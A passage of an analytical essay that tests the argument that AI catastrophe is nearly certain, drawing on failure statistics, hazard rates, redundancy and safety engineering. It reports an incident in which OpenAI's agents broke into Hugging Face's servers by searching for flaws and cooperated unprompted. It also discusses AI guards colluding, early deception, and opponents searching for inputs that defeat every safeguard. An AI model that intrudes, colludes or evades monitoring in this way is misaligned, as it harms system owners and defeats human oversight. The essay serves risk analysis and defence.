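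CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which spared computers that were switched off during that time. Computers running other operating systems were unaffected. The crash left people's data intact, so technicians could delete the faulty file and restart the machine, although they often had to visit each computer. If the update had erased the disks instead, it would have hit just as many computers, but the damage would have been much harder to undo.

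The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, which is on Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list, could have been far worse than either. Early-warning satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Petrov later said that another officer might well have reported an attack. His superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, so nobody knows how close the false alarm came to starting a war.

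### Why the worst case so far is not a ceiling

These accidents ended without a catastrophe, but the worst past accident may not be the worst possible one. Many kinds of loss follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extremely large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict.

Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found such a distribution in 2010 when they studied thefts and losses of personal data. The chance that an incident exposed more than V people's records fell roughly in proportion to V^(−0.7). Since 10^(−0.7) is about 0.2, about one in five incidents that exposed more than a million people's records would expose more than ten million. Doubling the number of incidents would make the typical largest one about 2.7 times as large.

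In 2016, Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest also found a heavy tail in ten years of American data breaches, though a less extreme one. They found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches. In a heavy-tailed distribution, new record sizes will occur now and then even if nothing is getting worse.

Heavy tails therefore give step 5 some support, because they are a reason not to infer q = 0 from the fact that no computer failure has killed millions. But we can't extend the curve for stolen records to human extinction. Losing a record doesn't kill anyone, and the number of people whose records could be stolen is limited. We also can't extend a curve of AI accidents that far without the kind of model that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing.

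### Does damage grow with capability?

Yampolskiy answered Fridman's objection by saying that today's systems can do only a certain amount of damage, so "when we fail, that's all we get". If developers build systems that can affect all of humanity, he expects the damage to be proportionate.

Recent assessments of frontier models give this some support. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models it had in July was low. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed that judgment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for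 confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. If they are right, the risk is low because current models have limited capabilities, and that won't last, because AI companies are working hard to make their models more capable.

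A second assessment, made with much more access to Anthropic's data, covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) also rates the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this danger. If AI speeds up its own development, the protection that comes from its limited capability could disappear quickly.

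Yampolskiy is right that capability matters, but "proportionate" is too strong. A system's capability limits how much damage its failure can do, and most failures do far less. A lorry can kill dozens of people, but one that breaks down usually stops at the side of the road. The Soviet warning system was part of an arrangement that could have killed hundreds of millions, but its failure in 1983 killed nobody. A superintelligence could also fail in minor ways, such as mistranslating a menu. Greater capability makes a catastrophic failure possible, so q is no longer zero, but it could still be anywhere between a tiny fraction and one.

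### Is losing control all or nothing?

If control of a superintelligence cannot partly fail, as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue, then every failure of control is catastrophic and q is at the top of that range.

A loss of control over present systems can be reversed. OpenAI and Hugging Face both regained control after the break-in of July 2026. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which makes sense only if some losses of control can be reversed.

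A superintelligence could be different, because once an AI can stop people from switching it off or changing it, they may never get another chance to correct it. From then on, control is all or nothing. Whether a failure gets that far depends on how fast events move and whether anyone notices in time. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker ask whether the effects of a superintelligence would be too quick for people to notice, or people too slow, but they leave the question open.

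The argument also switches between two definitions of "failure". If any mistake counts, the records of bugs and AI accidents show that f is high, but q is low because nearly all mistakes are survivable. If only an irreversible loss of control counts, q is close to one, but nobody has ever recorded such an event, so we can't estimate f from the records. To get near-certainty, someone would have to multiply the high f from the first definition by the high q from the second, which is a mistake because the two numbers refer to different kinds of failure.

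### Opponents who search for the fault

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that defenders have an infinite surface to protect, while attackers "only need to find one exploit". This is a much better argument, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a fault to appear by chance.

Suppose a program reads a 64-bit number and fails on exactly one value. If users fed it a million random numbers every second, they would need about 585,000 years on average to hit that value. An attacker who read the code might find it in an afternoon. Adams's estimates are for customers who run into faults during ordinary work. A 5,000-year fault can cause a failure on the day an attacker discovers it, so Adams's advice to leave such faults alone would be dangerous if one of them were a vulnerability.

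Attackers raise q as well as f. Accidents happen wherever there is a fault, which is usually somewhere harmless. A thief or saboteur picks the fault that does what they want, and a capable AI with aims of its own would do the same. OpenAI's agents, for instance, got into Hugging Face's servers by looking for flaws that would let them in.

So a fault's rarity in normal use doesn't protect against an intelligent opponent. But the opponent can exploit only faults that exist and are within its reach, and in 15 years nobody has found one in seL4's verified code. A program has a finite number of faults, and defenders can use the same AI to search for them. A single exploit is also enough only if no other defense stops the attacker. Hugging Face's monitoring, for example, detected the intruders after they had got past several protections.

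Yampolskiy accepts some of this. He told Fridman that defenders can "definitely keep up for a while", until "the cognitive gap is too big". He may be right, but his evidence comes from the history of burglary and hacking, where the attackers and defenders were all human, so it doesn't show what happens when one side is vastly more intelligent.

### If the goal itself is wrong

Many people who expect a catastrophe would say that failure rates are the wrong way to think about the problem. A wrong goal, unlike a dormant bug, influences everything an AI does. A superintelligence pursuing a goal incompatible with human survival would not be malfunctioning. It might also behave well for years, until it was powerful enough to act on that goal without being stopped, so a long period without incidents would be weak evidence that the goal was harmless.

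This objection is correct as far as it goes, and it means that the formula needs another term. Let p be the probability that a superintelligence has such a goal from the start and that nobody can stop it. A catastrophe from this source will follow sooner or later in that case, but only in that case, so its probability is at most p no matter how long anyone waits. If p is 10 percent, the probability of a catastrophe is still at most 10 percent after a thousand years. Someone who wants to show that this kind of catastrophe is 99 percent likely therefore has to show that p itself is about 99 percent.

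Building more systems could strengthen the argument, since each new one might have a bad goal. If every system had an independent 1 percent chance of a bad goal, the chance that at least one of 100 systems had one would be 63 percent. But the chances may not be independent, because developers tend to use similar training methods. In the extreme case, a method has a 99 percent chance of working for every system and a 1 percent chance of working for none. The chance of a bad goal then stays at 1 percent however many systems developers build with that method.

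Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. An AI with context-dependent misalignment is rather like a program with an ordinary fault, because something has to trigger the bad behaviour. So f and q still apply to it.

Anthropic considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" in its models. If a model did have it, the company thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Its reassurance therefore depends mostly on the first estimate, which Jurkovic and colleagues found the least convincing part.

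A superintelligence might have the wrong goal, and that is a serious reason to worry. But to estimate p, we need to understand how training shapes an AI's goals, and we can learn little about that from the records of software bugs, security breaches and AI accidents.

### What time adds

Yampolskiy's case for near-certainty depends mostly on time. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of one within the hundred years that Fridman asked about is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. For that chance to reach 99 percent, the annual risk would have to be about 4.5 percent.

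Fridman said the engineers he talks to generally put the probability of AI killing everyone at between 1 and 20 percent. He did not mention a period, but if it was a century, even 20 percent would mean a hazard of about 0.22 percent a year, about one-twentieth of what Yampolskiy's 99 percent requires.

However, there is no particular reason for the hazard to stay constant. If it starts at 1 percent a year and halves every ten years, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is only about 13 percent. Half of the total hazard comes in the first decade, a quarter in the second, and so on.

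A hazard can also keep falling forever and still make a catastrophe certain eventually, if it falls slowly enough. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a year and falls to half that after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30, and so on. The total chance of a catastrophe then approaches 100 percent, but it would take about 10²¹ years to reach 99 percent, roughly 70 billion times the present age of the universe. The table shows how much the chance of a catastrophe depends on how the hazard changes over time.

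| Hazard of catastrophe | Chance within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year throughout | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Starts at 1 percent, halves every ten years | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| Starts at 1 percent, falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 after 10, 20, 30 years | 7% | 21% | 37% |
| Starts at 0.1 percent, doubles every ten years | 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

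A catastrophe therefore becomes almost certain over time only if the yearly chance of one doesn't fall too fast. If a system failed once a year forever, but the share of failures that were catastrophic began at 1 percent and halved every decade, the chance of ever having a catastrophe would not exceed 13 percent.

There is some reason to expect ordinary software's risk of failure to fall over time, since programmers tend to find the most troublesome faults first. AI could be different, because companies keep replacing their models, run more copies of them and give them more to do. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also suggest that a superintelligence might discard its concern for people, much as some people raised to serve God later give up their faith. An AI that was safe at first could then become dangerous.

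If growing capability raises the hazard faster than safety work lowers it, Yampolskiy's conclusion follows quite quickly. In the last row of the table, the hazard starts ten times lower than in the other rows, but it grows, and the chance of a catastrophe reaches 99 percent after about 83 years. METR thinks the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, which makes a rising hazard easier to believe. But whether the hazard will rise depends on future AI and what people do about it, so counting past failures can't settle the question.

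Yampolskiy and Spellchecker dismiss confinement and safety engineering as temporary solutions that will at best delay the problems, but a delay can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a superintelligence would have some chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and research halves that chance every ten years, whether or not anyone has built one yet. The total chance of a catastrophe is 13 percent if developers build one when the yearly chance is 1 percent, but less than half a percent if they wait another 50 years.

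## Redundancy: building reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers can make a system fail less often without improving any of its parts. They install several parts that can each do the same job, so the system keeps working when one breaks. They call this redundancy. If redundancy works for AI safeguards, step 4 of Yampolskiy's argument has a gap, because every safeguard may fail at some time without all of them ever failing together.

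### Von Neumann's unreliable components

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) showed how far redundancy can go in principle. He gave the lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* when computers ran on vacuum tubes, which often malfunctioned. Von Neumann assumed that each component of a machine gives the wrong output with some small probability, and asked whether a machine made entirely of such components could still be right almost every time.

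His basic tool is the majority vote. Three copies of a machine do the same calculation, and another component passes on the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three possible pairs, and all three fail with probability p³, so the vote goes wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is 0.01, this is about 0.0003, so a single copy is more than 30 times as likely to fail as the trio. With five copies, the probability is about 0.00001.

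Voting helps only if each copy is right more often than not. When p, the chance that a copy is wrong, is above one half, the majority is usually wrong and voting is less reliable than using a single copy. Carlini and others defeated nearly all the AI defences they attacked, so a vote among those defences would be useless against attackers that skilled.

Developers more often stack safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, which engineers call defence in depth. This can work even if each safeguard is poor. Ten safeguards that each fail half the time would all fail only about once in 1,000 times, again provided that they fail independently.

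The component that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann pointed out that if a machine's answer comes from a single final component, the machine can't be more reliable than that component. So he replaced every wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7 percent do, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. Extra components push each bundle back towards having all or none of its wires carry a signal before errors build up.

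Von Neumann calculated how well this would work with components that go wrong once in 200 operations. A bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction about 3 percent of the time, but a bundle of 10,000 would malfunction only a few times in ten billion. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run for eight hours between errors, he estimated that every wire would have to be replaced with 14,000. He called this impractical with the technology of the time. The components also have to be fairly reliable. If they go wrong more than about 1 percent of the time, making the bundle larger can't bring the risk of malfunction below a certain level.

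So a system can be much more reliable than its parts. Von Neumann's machine can still fail, but its designers can make the probability of failure as small as they like by using more wires. Someone who argues that the whole must fail because every known part has failed has to explain why similar redundancy could not work for AI.

One possible explanation is that von Neumann assumed each component fails independently of everything else. He did this to keep the mathematics manageable, although he thought it "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another. Even with this assumption, he had to shuffle the wires in each bundle at random so that errors from the same source would not stay together and outvote the correct signals.

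### When one cause disables every copy

A common-cause failure occurs when several redundant parts fail together for the same reason. Suppose three units again fail 1 percent of the time each, but a tenth of those failures come from something that disables all three at once. The shared cause alone gives the trio a failure probability of 0.001. The units' separate failures, at 0.009 each, add about 0.00024 after voting. The total is about 0.0012, four times the figure for independent units, and the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of it.

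Adding two more units would almost eliminate the 0.00024 from independent failures but leave the 0.001 from the shared cause unchanged. Buying more units after that would waste money, and engineers could improve the system only by dealing with the shared cause.

A shared cause of this kind affected the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which track orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the main computer was supposed to switch to the backup.

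According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), about 37 seconds into the flight the software in both the active and backup units tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a 16-bit space, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Programmers had written the software for Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly, and on Ariane 5 the number was too large. The calculation that produced it served no purpose after lift-off. The backup unit detected an error and shut down, and the active unit did the same in the next 72-millisecond cycle. The main computer then treated the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

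The engineers had found seven variables that could overflow and protected four of them, but left the other three because they believed those numbers could never get too large. They also had a rule that a unit should shut down after any error. The Inquiry Board traced this rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip breaks in one unit, the chip in the other is probably fine, so switching over makes sense. But a software mistake is in both units, so both shut down even though their hardware was working. The Board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

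Different kinds of backup can fail from the same cause. When an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, the plant still had emergency diesel generators, and batteries in case the generators failed. The tsunami that followed flooded the generators and some of the batteries. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an agency official says the generators "were drowned." The water got past several layers of protection at once, and the cores of three reactors melted.

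One diesel generator, at Unit 6, kept working. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground. The operators shared its power between Units 5 and 6, and neither melted down. It did more good than another dozen generators beside the flooded ones would have. The agency's later findings, reprinted by the British pro-nuclear group SONE in *IAEA Fukushima Report*, retain defence in depth but call for more independent and more diverse layers, so that one hazard can't threaten all of them.

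### Programs written by different people

Identical copies of a program contain identical faults, so comparing their outputs can catch a broken chip but not a bug. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the versions' outputs. If the teams make different mistakes, two versions will rarely fail on the same input.

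Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to check a set of radar readings against 15 conditions, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further test cases and compared the 241 outputs each produced per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

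Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right outputs more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 of the test cases, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two test cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Several students, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all turned up at both universities, so shared teaching does not explain them. The student with the most experience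 of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that programmers and testers may catch the unusual mistakes but leave the common ones in the finished programs. In either case, keeping the programmers apart doesn't make their failures independent.

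Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misrepresenting it. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and the original paper said that Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other tasks. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it was useless, and advised against depending on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

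That evidence is hard to get for the systems that need it most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence when the required reliability is extremely high, because the testing would take far too long, as it would for a single program.

### The same task, given to AI

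N-version programming was also expensive, because it meant paying several teams to do the same work. AI agents that write code have largely removed this obstacle. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave such agents the specification from the 1986 experiment. They ran each of 23 language models in one of five agent systems and had it write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in all. In 48 of these, the program passed the 200 acceptance tests.

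On a million test cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including all 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected by chance. One very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, inflates the number expected by chance, which would be about 31 without it. This makes the excess look smaller than the one among the students.

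The published figures imply that 18 of the 21 faulty programs failed on the same 419 test cases, and that 16 of those programs failed on no other cases. They included programs in all three languages, written by models from competing companies.

The most common mistake involved two conditions that require the program to find the smallest circle containing three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger than necessary when the triangle is long and flat. A different problem arose partly because the specification did not make clear how to compare certain angles. Programmers who work separately from the same unclear document can all misread it in the same way.

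Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios of programs and found that the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. About 68 percent of the trios never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Voting is useful, but much of the improvement comes from outvoting the one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Without that program, voting lowers the average number of failures only from 173 to about 123. If all 48 programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed about 0.3 times in a million cases, and voting would have removed more than 99.9 percent of the failures instead of two-thirds.

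### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The 1980s experiment used only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve language models wrote programs for each problem in five programming languages, with three styles of instruction. The researchers threw out programs that failed basic tests and checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs. On average, about 66 percent of the program pairs for each problem failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On extreme inputs, such as the largest numbers a problem allowed, the figure was about 72 percent.

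They then measured how much of the possible benefit a vote delivers. If independent failures would have raised reliability by ten percentage points and the vote raised it by four, the vote delivered 0.4 of the gain. On average, groups of three programs delivered 0.43 and groups of five delivered 0.44. Groups of three from the same model delivered only 0.27. Combining different models helped far more than changing the programming language, and rewording the instructions made almost no difference. The most complementary pair of models reached 0.59 in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five.

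No combination of models did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, was right 98 percent of the time by itself, and the best pair was right 97 percent of the time. A developer who can identify the best model may therefore do better to use it alone. Voting is more attractive when nobody knows in advance which model is best.

Programs that fail in different ways may still share an underlying mistake. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when they should have used the arrangement of the values in it.

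These results come from one kind of task and from models that were not the best even in mid-2026. Nogueira and colleagues left out the strongest models partly because of the cost. In their data, the stronger a model was, the less its failures resembled those of other models. That trend would help redundancy if it continued, but research on other tasks has found the opposite. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. (On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.) Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models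 became more capable.

The question matters for safety because developers increasingly use AI to check AI. If a model overlooks a dangerous flaw in code, a second model reviewing it may overlook the flaw for the same reason. The evidence suggests that a reviewer from another family of models is better than a second copy of the same model, but not nearly as good as a reviewer whose errors were independent of the first model's.

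### Stacking safeguards on AI

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods meant to keep AI from causing harm. If an AI has ten layers of protection, each of which fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the layers always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single layer.

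The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but even a little overlap raises the risk greatly. If a circumstance that defeats every layer has a 1 percent chance of occurring, the total risk is at least 1 percent, which is 100 million times the figure for independent layers.

To see how much overlap to expect, Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for training or designing safe AI:

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
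- **RLAIF** is the same, except that another AI gives the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable AI, which may learn more than the supervisor could teach it directly.
- **Debate** has two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns inside a neural network that correspond to something like honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
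- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person divide a hard task among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the result, and repeats the process.

Dung and Mai ask whether each technique could fail in each of seven circumstances. The technique might be so expensive that developers don't use it. AI might become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. A model might learn early in its training to pretend to be safe. Several AIs might collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging an answer might be no easier than producing it. A model might learn to behave well in training but not elsewhere. In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the technique could fail in that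 circumstance.

| Technique | Too costly | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging is hard | Good behaviour only in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
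| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to present methods, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five weaknesses, so using them together would give much less protection than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. According to the table, both could fail only in the last circumstance, where good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to other situations. Only Scientist AI avoids that problem, but Dung and Mai expect such a system to be much less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive to build something else.

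The paper describes its analysis as highly exploratory and uncertain, and it should not carry much weight. The table doesn't always match the text, which says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that very capable AI could be a problem for Scientist AI. A "yes" in the table means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible. Two techniques with a "yes" for early deception could still fail on different occasions, so the table shows where failures might coincide but not how often they would.

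Dung and Mai also leave out safeguards that work after training, such as monitoring, though they consider them promising additional layers. In July 2026, Hugging Face's monitoring detected OpenAI's agents even though their training had not stopped them. Monitoring can work in such a case because it doesn't depend on the agents having good aims.

Their practical advice follows from the arithmetic whether or not the table is right. A safeguard that fails for different reasons from the existing ones can add more protection than a more reliable safeguard that fails for the same reasons. Suppose a safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, and developers can add one of two others. The first also fails 10 percent of the time, but it fails in half of the cases where the existing safeguard does, so both fail together 5 percent of the time. The second fails 30 percent of the time, but independently of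 the existing safeguard, so both fail together only 3 percent of the time. Developers who compared only the individual failure rates would choose the first, even though the second makes the system more reliable.

### An opponent who looks for the overlap

All these calculations assume that failures are accidental. An accident that gets past one independent layer will rarely get past the rest, but an opponent who can search for a rare fault can also search for an input that gets past every layer.

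Suppose three safeguards check a 64-bit number, and each wrongly accepts one number in 1,000, independently of the others. Only one number in a billion would get past all three, so they would very probably stop a number produced by accident. But an opponent needs to find only one of the roughly 18 billion numbers that all three would accept.

An opponent can also attack whatever the safeguards have in common, such as the computer they run on or the people who maintain them. If the safeguards include other AI systems, they may share the opponent's aims. Dung and Mai include collusion and early deception on their list for this reason. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, mostly copies of one model, cooperated without anyone telling them to. If developers had used more copies of that model as guards, the guards might have joined the attack.

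Extra layers can still help against an opponent. Someone who has to get past three safeguards may need many attempts, and each failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice. But the layers' failure rates in ordinary use don't show how often an opponent would defeat them all, so developers can't multiply those rates to estimate the chance that a hostile AI will escape.

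## Graceful degradation and recovery: what safe industries do when something breaks

Redundancy makes failure rarer, but some faults and attackers will still get past every layer. So train and aircraft designers also plan for what happens after a failure.

If a train's control system can no longer detect whether the track ahead is clear, the train can usually brake to a stop, and a stationary train seldom hurts anyone. Engineers call this condition a safe state. An airliner at 35,000 feet can't stop, so it has to keep flying with whatever still works. Graceful degradation means losing some functions after a fault instead of failing completely. Recovery is the return to normal afterwards, for example by going back to an older version of the software.

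### Red signals, control laws and staged releases

Many railways detect trains with a track circuit, which was invented in the 1870s. A weak current runs through the rails and holds an electromagnetic switch, called a relay, closed. The signal can show green only while the relay is closed. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay opens and the signal turns red. The relay also opens if a wire snaps, a rail breaks or the battery runs down, so most faults stop traffic without anybody having to notice them. Some newer railways instead use radio to give each train permission to travel as far as a certain point, and the train brakes if the messages stop.

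This protection fails when a fault produces the same signal as a clear track. In June 2009, a faulty track circuit on the Washington Metro failed to detect a stationary train, and the next train ran into it, killing nine people.

On an Airbus A320, the pilot's stick sends requests to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Under the usual rules, called normal law, the computers block any request that would stall the aircraft, roll it too steeply or overstress it. If enough sensors or computers fail, the aircraft drops to alternate law, which keeps only some of those protections. The next level down is direct law, under which the control surfaces follow the stick.

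Each step down in automation leaves the pilots with more to do, often when they are already confused. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls dropped to alternate law, a mode that doesn't prevent a stall. The aircraft could still fly, but one of the pilots kept pulling the nose up until it stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Graceful degradation had worked as designed, but it relied on a crew who did not understand what was happening.

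Software companies limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. They might send it to 1 percent of customers first, watch for crashes, and then either continue or restore the old version. CrowdStrike did not do this with its faulty update of July 2024. If it had started with 1 percent, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases.

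The first stage of a rollout catches only the faults that appear quickly. Suppose an update contains a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running. If 10,000 computers run the update for a week, they run for about 192 years in total, so the chance of seeing the fault is about 4 percent. Undoing an update can also be difficult, because a computer that keeps crashing can't download the repair.

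### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 on its way from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down in smooth air. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of US accident records, the plane lost about 100 feet of altitude. The autopilot stayed on throughout. Twenty-two people had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. It suspected a recent version of the software in the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. In the worst case, the computer could move the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down, so far that the aircraft exceeded its structural limits, according to EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator (*Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, 2026). EASA and its American counterpart issued emergency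 orders on the day of the announcement. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before each aircraft could carry passengers again.

About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than 100 left to modify. ch-aviation reports that the repair on newer aircraft mostly meant reversing the recent update, which took a few hours at most. Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

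Investigators have not settled the cause. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, says solar radiation was normal on the day of the flight, and Asianet Newsable reports that he suspects a cosmic ray from outside the solar system.

Designers have long protected aircraft against such flips. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, recalls working on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380. Redundant channels were the main protection, but the programmers also stored every critical value three times so that the software could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. Daniels guesses that the new A320 software added a function that the other channels did not check and that had too little protection of its own.

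The airlines could make their aircraft safe without waiting to find out whether he was right, because they could go back to an older version of the software. The recall also depended on knowing where every affected aircraft was, and on regulators having the power to ground it. Even so, airlines kept flying aircraft with the suspect software for the four weeks between the incident and the recall.

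### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, the engines made the pilot's controls feel lighter than the rules allow, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wings meet the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

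At the time, Boeing defended relying on a single sensor as acceptable if a trained pilot could recover quickly with established procedures, according to AVweb's *Boeing Confirms 737 MAX Software Changes, Defends Design*. The pilots were in effect the backup, but most did not know that MCAS existed. A report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds.

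On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to switch off the motor that MCAS was using. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention that the crew had switched off the motor. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

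Within days, the US regulator ordered crews to follow a revised procedure, which again relied on the pilots. The aircraft kept flying, and in March 2019 another faulty sensor led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX with 157 people on board. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after that crash.

In the redesign described by the FAA (2022), the US regulator, the aircraft compares both sensors, and MCAS does not act on their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A broken sensor therefore disables a function the aircraft rarely needs. MCAS can push the nose down only once each time the angle is too steep, and never too far for the pilots to overcome with the control column. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of this system, safety not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

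The 737 MAX shows that an industry's good safety record is not a guarantee. Methods for tolerating a bad sensor were well known, and the House committee's staff found that a Boeing employee had raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of the plane's MCAS software. Because of production pressure and weak oversight, nobody made the necessary changes until 346 people had died.

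### How flying became safer

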